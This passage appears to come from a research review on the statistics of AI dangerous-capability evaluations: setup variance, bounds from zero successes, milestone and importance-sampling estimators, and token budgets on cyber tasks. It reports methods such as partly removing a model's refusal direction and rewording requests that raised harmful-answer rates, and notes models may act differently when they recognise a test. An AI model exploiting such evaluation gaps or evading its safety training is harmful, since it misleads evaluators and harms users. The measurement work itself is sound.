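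Shared weaknesses matter when someone uses the result to judge what other people could get the model to do. An evaluator who only wants the average rate under one specified setup can ignore them, because the choice of setup is part of the question.

### How much setups differ in practice

For well-developed harnesses on ordinary work tasks, 8 points is probably too high. The scores published by Yao and colleagues give a standard deviation across the seven harnesses of 1.4 to 3.0 points for nine of the ten models, and nearly 15 for Qwen3.8-27B. They ran each combination of model and harness once, so these figures include some luck. Messing analysed about 22,000 runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and found a standard deviation of 3.5 points for particular pairings of model and harness, which is enough to change conclusions. The leaderboard's published intervals, which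 only count reruns of the same 89 tasks, separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing included the variation between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals separated none of them. Messing advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

Other comparisons show bigger differences. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one scaffold option shifted GPT-4o's success rate by 26.7 percentage points, but the test was so small that this was a difference of only four tasks.

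Liu and Han point out that almost all such figures come from single runs, so part of the difference between harnesses may be luck. They ran seven models with three harnesses and then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did running the same harness again. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between harnesses in eight of twelve comparisons. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, also found little effect for seven of nine models, whose scores differed by at most 2.3 points across harnesses. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects.

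But Liu and Han also found exceptions, and which harness did better depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it did not continue replies that hit the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led one of the other harnesses by 14 points. The typical difference between harnesses is therefore a poor guide to the worst case. An evaluator with one setup can't tell from reruns whether its harness works unusually badly with the model. Trying another harness could show this, but a small suite makes the difference hard to detect. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a comparison would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

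All of these studies compared finished products on ordinary work. Differences may well be larger in dangerous-capability tests, where refusals are more common and evaluators often build their own scaffolds.

### An experiment with reworded questions

Jo and Wilson tested whether the wording of a benchmark introduces a shared error. Traditional test theory assumes that a person's mistakes on an exam are random and average out. They argue that this assumption fails for language models, which respond systematically to phrasing, and that benchmark questions tend to share a style because the same people or software wrote them.

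Researchers gave seven small open-weight models (1 to 7 billion parameters) eight sets of short questions, such as which of two words rhymes with a third or whether an argument is valid. For each question, they compared the model's accuracy on the original wording with its average accuracy over 20 rewordings that kept the meaning. The two differed systematically in 38 of the 56 combinations of model and question set, by up to 15 points. On one set, a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters scored higher than the 4-billion-parameter version on the original wording, but lower on the rewordings. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the differences reached about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions.

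A wording error shared by all runs can make a model look better or worse than it is. On the rhyming questions, the original wording lowered one model's score and raised the scores of two others.

Jo and Wilson use a clustered bootstrap to put an interval around the average. It draws questions at random from the benchmark, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set. It keeps all the rewordings of each drawn question together, averages their scores and then averages over the questions. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages forms the interval. This stops 20 rewordings of one question from counting as 20 separate questions. But because the procedure only resamples questions, the interval doesn't widen to account for influences on all of them, such as the temperature, the time allowed for reasoning or a style common to all the rewordings. A revised version of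 the paper accordingly describes rewording as a check on robustness rather than a way to recover the true score.

Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may come from how answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that rigid rules for extracting answers often exaggerate it. On one set of science questions, the rankings of open models under different prompts had an average correlation of 0.30 when answers were scored with such rules and 0.92 when a language model judged them. Jo and Wilson also used extraction rules, though fairly flexible ones. If those rules caused some of the variation in their results, the models are less sensitive to wording than the experiment suggests, but the scores still contained an error that rerunning the same prompt would not have removed.

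### From correlated errors to underestimated capability

Correlation between runs doesn't by itself bias an average. Suppose half of all setups add 8 points to a model's score, the other half subtract 8, and an evaluator picks one at random. The result will be 8 points off, but over many such evaluations the errors cancel. Each estimate is still much less certain than its error bars imply.

Shared errors lead to underestimation only if they mostly lower performance. This is usually plausible in tests of dangerous capabilities, because a missing tool, a refusal, a crash or a small token budget can easily turn a success into a failure and rarely does the reverse. Leaked answers and overly helpful hints, however, raise performance. If the target is the reachable rate, which is the true success rate of the best setup available to the actor, the condition partly holds by definition, because no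 other available setup can have a higher true rate.

This also limits what evaluators gain from varying the setup, because a crossed design estimates how well the average setup performs, not the best one. Suppose five setups in the 50-task example score 20%, 26%, 30%, 34% and 40%. The average is 30%, and a 95% interval based on the spread of the five scores runs from about 21% to 39%. This interval excludes the developer's 40% threshold, although one of the five setups reached it. That setup's score may be partly luck, and picking the best of several scores biases the estimate upward. But a well-resourced attacker would use the best setup they could find, and adding more setups of the same quality would only narrow the interval around 30%.

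## What can be concluded when a model almost never succeeds?

If a model fails all 100 independent runs, its success rate under that setup is probably below 3%. These failures are much weaker evidence about other setups, or about an attacker who makes many attempts and keeps the progress from each. Researchers have looked for ways to estimate how often rare successes occur without waiting to observe one, but two methods from 2024 greatly underestimated models' capabilities.

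### Upper limits from zero successes

If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^n, as before. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 100 runs without a success, the upper limit on the success rate is 3.0%, and after 520 it is 0.57%. The same reasoning applies equally well to the failure rate of a system that has not failed in any trial. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives upper limits on the failure rate of 13.9% after 20 flawless trials and 5.8% after 50.

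A model whose true success rate is above the 95% upper confidence limit would have had at least a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Lower rates are hard to exclude. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of failing all 100 of 100 runs, so 100 failures do little to distinguish it from a model that can't do the task at all.

### When every failure comes from the same setup

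The 3% limit applies only to the setup that the evaluators used. To generalize to other setups, they have to allow for the possibility that theirs is a poor one. One way is to treat the setup's success probability as a random draw from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is m = α/(α + β), and the intraclass correlation between runs that share a setup is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). The number of successes then follows a beta-binomial distribution.

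Bay and Yearick give a formula for the probability of no success in n runs, which can be written as a product of n factors:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1).

Each factor is the chance that the next run fails, given that all the earlier runs failed. The factors rise towards 1 because each failure makes it more likely that the setup is bad and that the next run will fail too.

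If ρ = 0.3, then α + β = 1/0.3 − 1 = 2.33, so α = 2.33m and β = 2.33(1 − m). The upper limit is the mean m at which the probability that all 100 runs fail equals 5%. Solving numerically gives m ≈ 0.30, with α ≈ 0.71 and β ≈ 1.62. At these values, the first run has a 70% chance of failing. If every earlier run has failed, the tenth has a 94% chance of failing and the hundredth has a 99.3% chance.

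A model that fails 100 times in one setup could still have an average success rate of 30% across setups, ten times the 3% upper limit for independent runs. In such a population of setups, the model would succeed less than 1% of the time in about one in eighteen, and the evaluators may have picked one of those.

| Runs, all failures | Upper limit if independent | Upper limit if ρ = 0.1 | Upper limit if ρ = 0.3 |
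| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 37% | 56% |
| 100 | 3% | 13% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 7% | 20% |

If runs are independent, ten times as many failures lower the upper limit on the success rate by a factor of about ten, but if runs are correlated with ρ = 0.3, going from 100 failures to 1,000 lowers it only from 30% to 20%.

Kaur recommends modelling the dependence between runs directly and warns against putting the effective number of runs, 3.3 in this case, into the formula for independent runs. The effective number is designed to give the right variance, not the right probability of zero successes. Using it in the formula here gives a limit of 60%, twice the beta-binomial answer.

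A correlation of 0.3 is a strong assumption. At an average success rate of 30%, it means that rates across setups have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The earlier example assumed 8 points, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.03 and would put the limit after 100 failures at 6%. A large spread is more plausible for a single difficult task, where one missing tool can make every run fail, than for the average over a varied suite.

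Evaluators can't estimate the correlation from failures alone, because the results don't vary. They have to estimate it from other setups, or from similar tasks that the model sometimes solves. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Polo and Mesquita (2026) fit mixtures of beta distributions to repeated trials, and point out that the same statistical model can describe how success varies across configurations instead of across tasks.

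The shape of the distribution of success rates across setups also matters. Suppose one setup in twenty has a fault that makes every run fail, while the other nineteen always succeed. An evaluator with one setup has a 5% chance of seeing only failures, however many runs they make. No number of failures under that setup could rule out this scenario at the 95% level, even though the average success rate across setups is 95%.

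Evaluators can lower the upper limit on the success rate by spreading runs across several setups. With ρ = 0.3, 20 failures under each of five independently chosen setups give an upper limit of about 10%, compared with 30% for 100 failures under one setup. Both limits apply only to the average success rate across setups, and the rate under the best setup could be higher.

### How much reassurance a clean result can give

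Kaur defines a test's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between "dangerous" and "acceptable" within a fixed testing budget. A developer can use it to decide how far a result with no successes should change the decision, which can't be judged from an upper limit. When a test only counts successes, zero is the most reassuring possible result.

Kaur compares a dangerous model that succeeds at rate p with an acceptable one that succeeds half as often. If neither hypothesis has any other advantage, zero successes in n independent runs shift the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of

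[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]^n.

A clean result is weaker evidence when the dangerous behaviour is rarer. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 items. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the odds shift by a factor of about 14 when p is 1%, but by only 1.3 when p is 0.1%.

| Success rate of the dangerous model | Runs for a 5% chance of missing it | Runs to shift the odds tenfold | Runs to shift the odds a hundredfold |
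| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The last column applies to the regulator in the earlier example, who needed a hundredfold shift. Kaur treats 100,000 short prompts as a feasible maximum, which is just enough for that shift at a rate of 0.01%. Long agentic tasks cost far more per run, and an evaluator who can afford only 100 runs gets a factor of about 1.7 when p is 1%.

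These figures depend on which rates are compared. Distinguishing a 1% rate from a zero rate takes only about half as many runs as distinguishing it from a 0.5% rate. The figures also concern how often a model succeeds, rather than whether it can succeed at all. With p at 1%, even one success in 520 runs favours the acceptable model, because the dangerous one would be expected to succeed about five times. The success still proves that the model can do the task, but it suggests that the model does so rarely under this setup.

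Besides adding runs, evaluators can get stronger evidence from failure by using a test on which the success rates of capable and incapable models differ more. For example, an expert might run a campaign, adapting each attempt to the previous one, that gets a success from 90% of capable models and 10% of incapable ones (through lenient grading, say). One failed campaign would then raise the odds that the model is incapable by a factor of (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 9, and three independent failed campaigns would raise them by a factor of 729. In Kaur's calculation, if a dangerous model succeeded on 0.1% of fixed prompts, it would take about 4,400 of those prompts to shift the odds by a factor of 9.

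To establish the 90% figure, evaluators need to try the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them. The control can mislead if the new model needs different elicitation, or if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Evaluators can also easily overcount campaigns. If an expert makes a hundred attempts, each informed by the last, that is one campaign. A second campaign is independent only if it starts afresh, with a different operator or random seed. Even so, failure with a procedure that works nine times out of ten on a suitable control is much better evidence that a model lacks the ability than a few hundred failures with a prompt that nobody has seen work.

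### Multiplying the success rates of milestones

Rare successes are a particular problem in long tasks, because a model has to get every step right in the same run. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing such tasks into milestones. Evaluators start the model from a point where the earlier milestones are already complete, measure how often it passes the next one, and multiply the rates:

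P(task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × P(milestone 3, given 2) × …

The starting point can be a solution written by a human or an earlier run in which the model got that far.

Suppose a task has three milestones, and the model passes each with probability 10%. It completes the task in one run out of 1,000, so 100 full runs will probably all fail. If evaluators instead test each milestone 100 times, they can expect about ten successes on each. They can then multiply the three measured success rates to estimate the rate for the full task. The standard error of this estimate is about half the true rate, compared with more than three times the true rate for 100 full runs.

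Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, analysed the method as a Monte Carlo estimator, meaning one that estimates a probability from repeated random trials. They proved that milestones reduce the variance whenever the product formula holds. With N full runs, the variance is p(1 − p)/N. With N attempts at each milestone, whose rates p₁, p₂, … multiply to p, it is approximately

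(p²/N) × [(1/p₁ − 1) + (1/p₂ − 1) + …].

Dividing both variances by p²/N leaves 1/p − 1 for full runs and the bracket for milestones. If we write x₁ for 1/p₁ − 1 and so on, the bracket is x₁ + x₂ + … and the full-run value is (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)… − 1. Multiplying out the full-run value gives the same sum plus products of the x's, which are never negative, so the full-run variance is at least as large as the milestone variance. The milestone formula omits some small terms of the exact variance, but the conclusion still holds when they are included.

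The proof does not cover bias, which Højmark and colleagues measured on ten tasks, such as debugging a program or following a trail of puzzles through a set of folders. They tested GPT-4o and, for some tasks, the weaker GPT-3.5. Each task had two to eight milestones, and they ran 100 full attempts per task and 100 attempts per milestone. They scored the full attempts under two rules. The strict rule required the model to submit the right value for every milestone in the right order, as the method assumes. The ordinary rule counted only the final answer.

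The measured success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for one of the ten tasks under the strict rule and for seven under the ordinary rule. Under the ordinary rule, the milestone estimate was also too low for all ten. The table shows five of the tasks.

| Task | Success rate, final answer only | Success rate, every milestone required | Milestone estimate | Upper end of milestone interval |
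| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trail of puzzles | 79% | 46% | 39% | 48% |
| Quantities of freon gas | 91% | 58% | 56% | 65% |
| Debugging a program | 40% | 30% | 36% | 45% |
| Modifying a script twice | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 96% | 95% | 97% |

The milestone method is biased because it counts only one route to the goal, so it misses successes in which the model skips a step, changes the order or finds another way. In the first row, for example, GPT-4o reached the right final answer in 33 of the 100 runs without submitting every milestone correctly and in order. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which suited the method. They expect the bias to be larger in open-ended work such as debugging a large codebase, where there are many valid places to start.

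Some of the seven misses are more convincing than others. Each measured rate comes from only 100 runs, so the two that exceed the interval by less than two percentage points could easily be due to luck. But the rates for the trail of puzzles and the freon task exceed it by 31 and 26 points. The tasks were also mostly easy. Only one had a success rate below 20%, so the experiment gives little direct evidence about very rare successes, where evaluators would most want to use milestones.

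### Counting an expert's help

For milestones that a model never passes, Phuong and colleagues proposed a method called expert best-of-N. Whenever the model has to act, it generates N possible continuations. Software sorts them from the most to the least probable according to the model, and a human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks number i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by

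1 / (i(i + 1)).

The factor is 1/2 for the first continuation, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These factors sum to 1 over all positions, so they form a probability distribution. The final estimate is the probability of guessing all of the expert's choices by drawing from that distribution. It measures how much information the expert supplied, not the model's probability of succeeding alone.

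The difference is clearest in an easy task. If a task has ten steps and every continuation at each step makes progress, the model would always succeed without help. But if the expert always picks the first continuation, the method's estimate of the model's success rate is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%.

Højmark and colleagues tested almost exactly this case. In their repeated-doubling task, the model submits 1, doubles it, submits the result, and so on for eight milestones. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 96% of full runs, but the expert best-of-N estimate was 0.4%, which is (1/2)^8. The method underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks, usually by a factor of more than ten. These estimates are rough because they come from three expert-guided runs per task, but the researchers left out guided runs that failed, which can only have raised the estimates.

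No conversion table could fix the method, because an easy task with enough trivial steps added gets the same estimate as a hard one. Adding one trivial step, such as printing "hello world" after fixing a bug, halves the estimate but barely changes the real success rate.

Importance sampling, an established statistical technique, gives the correct factor. It draws samples from a distribution q in which the rare event is common, and weights each sample by p/q, the ratio of its probability under the original distribution to its probability under the new one. When almost every continuation makes progress, the expert's choice hardly changes the distribution, so the correct factor is close to 1, but expert best-of-N never uses a factor above 1/2.

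### When the attacker keeps their progress

Even a correct success rate for one run doesn't determine the risk from many attempts, because attempts at a long task may build on one another. An attacker who has found a password still has it after the next step fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this matters, using a published result from Phuong and colleagues. In a task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided attempts at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues reported an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one full run.

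The reanalysis deals with a longer campaign. It counts each try at a single milestone as one attempt, and finds how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If all four milestones are equally difficult, the highest rate compatible with 40 failures is the solution of

(1 − p)^40 = 0.025,

which is 8.8% per milestone.

If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, which have a probability of 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. In a campaign of B attempts, such a streak can begin at B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3)/16,600. That stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. (A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185.)

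If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures between them. At 8.8% per attempt, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11. The same 40 failures therefore support the 1% limit for only 10 attempts instead of 169. With 169 attempts at this rate, such an agent would complete the task more than 99.9% of the time.

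More testing widens the difference. With 40 failures at each milestone instead of ten, the limit holds for 37,061 attempts if failures erase progress and for 37 if they don't. In many real attacks, a failure erases some completed steps but not others. An evaluator who doesn't know which milestones an attacker would keep after a failure should use the smaller number.

All these limits rely on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that success rates measured from prepared starting points are at least as high as those in a real campaign, whatever has happened earlier in that campaign. The test itself provides no evidence for this. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, or if the situations it creates for itself are easier to continue from than the prepared ones. The limits also require the milestones to be the only route to the goal,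 which was often untrue in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues.

A shared cause can also break the assumption. Suppose a hidden circumstance, such as whether a tool works, makes every attempt succeed in 10% of campaigns and every attempt fail in the rest. Evaluators who test two milestones in separate campaigns measure a 10% success rate for each, then multiply the rates to estimate a 1% chance of passing both. But an agent that passes the first milestone in a campaign will also pass the second, so the true chance is 10%.

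A modest elicitation gap at each milestone can also become a large one for the whole task, because the estimate for the whole task is the product of the milestone success rates. If a better scaffold doubled the success rate at each of four milestones, the model would be sixteen times as likely to pass all four.

### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

Importance sampling has recently become practical for language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. Harmful answers that testers rarely see can still appear over many runs. Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of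 them.

To avoid generating 10,000 answers, the researchers altered each model so that it refused less often. They compared the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, found the direction that separates the two, and partly removed it. They then sampled answers from the altered model and had another language model judge which were harmful. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, and counted harmless answers as zero. The average over all the sampled answers estimates how often the original model gives a harmful answer. These estimates matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

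This method avoids both biases that Højmark and colleagues found. Where the original and altered models behave alike, p/q is 1, so an easy step leaves the estimate unchanged. The judge assesses only the answer, so a harmful answer counts however the model reaches it. On average over many repetitions, the estimate is exactly right for the judge's definition of harm, provided the altered model can produce every harmful answer the original can.

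An estimate can be correct on average and still be too low in almost every evaluation. Suppose there are two kinds of harmful answer, and the original model gives each one once in 10,000 samples. The altered model gives the first kind 10% of the time and the second only once in 100,000 samples. In 99.5% of evaluations with 500 samples, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. In the other 0.5%, it appears with a weight of 10, because the original model gives it ten times as often, and the estimate rises to about 2%, a hundred times the true rate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, emphasise that evaluators can't detect this problem from the observed weights, because the missing answers are the ones with large weights.

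Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only where ordinary sampling had found at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so the agreement is untested for much rarer behaviour. Yang and colleagues tested their method on events with known probabilities as low as one in a billion. They trained the altered model to make the event more likely while penalising it for straying too far from the original. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, this needs no examples of the event. For events rarer than one in ten million in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the 95th-percentile error was still a factor of about 16. Many of these events were as simple as the presence of certain words.

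*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that searching for inputs that trigger a rare output often fails in the rarest cases, giving an estimate of exactly zero. The paper compares two alternatives that work on a model's internal activations. One, related to the milestone method called multilevel splitting, was more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The other tended to overestimate, but could perform better when underestimates counted for much more. That weighting is closer to the priorities of an evaluator who would rather raise a false alarm than miss a danger.

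None of these experiments involved an agent using tools over a long task. Long runs are a serious obstacle because a run's weight is the product of the weights of all its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% per token, always in the same direction, the run's weight changes by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. Angell and colleagues' method also needs access to the model's parameters, which outside evaluators often lack.

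Better sampling also doesn't show how a model would respond under a different setup. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the difference somewhat, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the wordings with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful answers. An evaluator who tried only the original wording could have estimated its probability perfectly and still underestimated a user's chance of getting a harmful answer by rewording the request by a factor of about 200,000.

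## How much does the compute allowed per run change the estimate?

A larger token budget changes almost nothing on some tests, but on others it determines whether the model succeeds at all. One example of the latter is The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network described earlier, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have measured a success rate of zero.

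### Runs that stop before they finish

Let T be the number of tokens a model would use before it first succeeds at a task, with everything in the setup except the budget held fixed. If the model would never succeed, T is infinite. A test with a budget of t tokens per run estimates

F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

the probability that the model succeeds within the budget. If a run reaches t without a success, the evaluator learns only that T is greater than t. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive.

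More runs with the same budget give a more precise estimate of F(t) but no information about larger budgets. After 100 failures at 2.5 million tokens, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% for F(2.5 million), but F(50 million) could still be anything up to 100%.

In the invented 50-task example, suppose the success rate rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in the token budget per run. With ten times the budget, the evaluator's rate would rise from 30% to 40%, which is the developer's threshold. With about 32 times the budget, it would reach the attacker's 45%. The difference in budget alone could therefore explain the whole elicitation gap.

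If an evaluator records when each success occurs in runs with a large budget, they can also estimate F for every smaller budget, provided the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. A graph of the success rate against the tokens used is called an inference-scaling curve (inference means running a trained model).

To save money, the evaluator can extend only some of the runs. Suppose 4 of 20 runs succeed within 5 million tokens. The evaluator picks 4 of the 16 unfinished runs at random and lets them continue to 50 million, and one of them succeeds. About 80% of runs are unfinished at 5 million tokens, and about three quarters of those are still unfinished at 50 million, so the estimated success rate at 50 million is

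1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 40%.

This is the Kaplan–Meier estimator from medical statistics. It works only if the evaluator doesn't favour promising runs when choosing which to extend, and with four extended runs the result is very rough. AISI also made fewer runs at large budgets on The Last Ones. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives averages for three older models from 15 runs up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 runs up to 100 million.

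### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured inference-scaling curves for AISI. The study covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, but only two models attempted all seven. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. For the other two benchmarks, the study reuses earlier AISI results on cyber tasks. Ten models attempted a set of 71 short hacking exercises, and five attempted The Last Ones.

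The researchers combined three simple techniques:

- token budgets of 5 to 30 million per run in the main experiment, and of 50 or 100 million on the cyber tasks
- context compaction, which replaces the older part of a long run with a summary by the model, so that it can continue when the full text would no longer fit in its working memory
- up to 999 submissions per run in the main experiment, with a second model ending the run if three answers in a row were essentially the same

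Each model made five runs per task in each of two conditions. In one, it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct answer. In the other, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. All the cyber runs included feedback on success.

The table shows how much the average score rose between the budget that other evaluators typically use and the largest budget in the study. Where typical budgets vary, the comparison starts from the top of their range. The figures after ± show the spread across models. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, calculated by dividing each gain by log₁₀(largest budget / typical budget).

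| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
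| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench scores rose little in total because the budget grew by only about a third. Relative to that increase, they rose nearly as steeply as FrontierMath scores, though such a small budget range gives only a rough estimate of the slope. The starting budget also explains an apparent conflict with AISI's blog post, which reports that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of that improvement comes before budgets reach the top of the typical range.

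HealthBench is the clearest case of a flat curve. Its budget grew more than 600-fold and its scores barely moved.

For the two large average gains, the spread between models is almost as large as the gain itself. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks in this study, so going from never solving one task to always solving it would raise a model's score by 8.3 points.

On the hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, by a criterion that is easy to meet. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as rising if doubling the budget from 25 to 50 million tokens adds at least 0.3 percentage points, which is equivalent to 1 point per tenfold increase. With five runs on each of 71 tasks, two additional successes are enough.

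An earlier experiment by AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, provides better evidence that the late gains matter. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million.

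### Why a small budget hides more of a newer model's ability

McFadyen and colleagues divide progress between model generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, a rule meant to exclude tasks it solved once by luck. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it writes to solve them.

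Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which leaves out The Last Ones because it is a single task. They were more reliable on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency gains were significant on only four of the six. On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the hacking exercises, reach and reliability improved most on the harder tasks.

Harder tasks tend to take more tokens, so a small budget cuts off many of the successes that distinguish a newer model from an older one. The older model loses fewer successes because it would have failed those tasks anyway. If newer models only solved the same tasks with fewer tokens, a small budget would show their progress well, because more of their successes would fit within it.

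Suppose an older model can solve 20 of 50 tasks, each with less than 2 million tokens. A newer model can solve 35, of which 25 take less than 2 million tokens and 10 take between 10 and 50 million. The newer model leads by 5 tasks with a budget of 2 million tokens and by 15 with a budget of 50 million.

AISI found a similar effect in its estimates of time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models on AISI's hacking exercises, it was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would be enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

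The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the 2-hour one because it extrapolates beyond the tasks tested. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the longest task in AISI's time-horizon tests takes a human 12 hours. AISI had kept the 2.5-million-token limit partly to make results comparable over time, and partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon.

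Newer models are also not better at everything. Depending on the benchmark, they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

A fixed budget affects long tasks most. AISI compared the time a skilled human needs for a task with the fewest tokens that any model used to solve it. The comparison covers 78 of AISI's hacking exercises and 211 software tasks from METR. In both sets, the relationship was roughly a power law:

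tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0.

A task that takes a human ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend.

AISI also offers a rule of thumb: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These token counts rise much faster than the fitted power law predicts. With an exponent of 1.0, an hour-long task should need 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but the rule of thumb gives it about a thousand times as many. The rule is therefore too crude for setting a budget.

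The exponent may be off because the data include only tasks that some model solved within its budget. Leaving out the long tasks that would have needed the most tokens makes the line look flatter than it is. But easy tasks have more successful runs from which to pick the one that used the fewest tokens, which makes the line look steeper.

If the relationship holds, a token budget that is ample for one-hour tasks can be far too small for 20-hour ones. Giving every task the same budget would then lower measured success on longer tasks, even if the model were equally able to do all of them.

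### One long run or several short ones

An attacker with a total of B tokens can spend them all on one run or divide them among k shorter ones. For a given task, the single run succeeds with probability F(B). If the shorter runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − F(B/k))^k.

On a task like The Last Ones, where successes took at least 30 million tokens, ten runs of 10 million tokens would probably all fail, while one run of 100 million might succeed. On a task that the model either solves quickly or gets wrong from the start, ten short runs are usually better than one long run.

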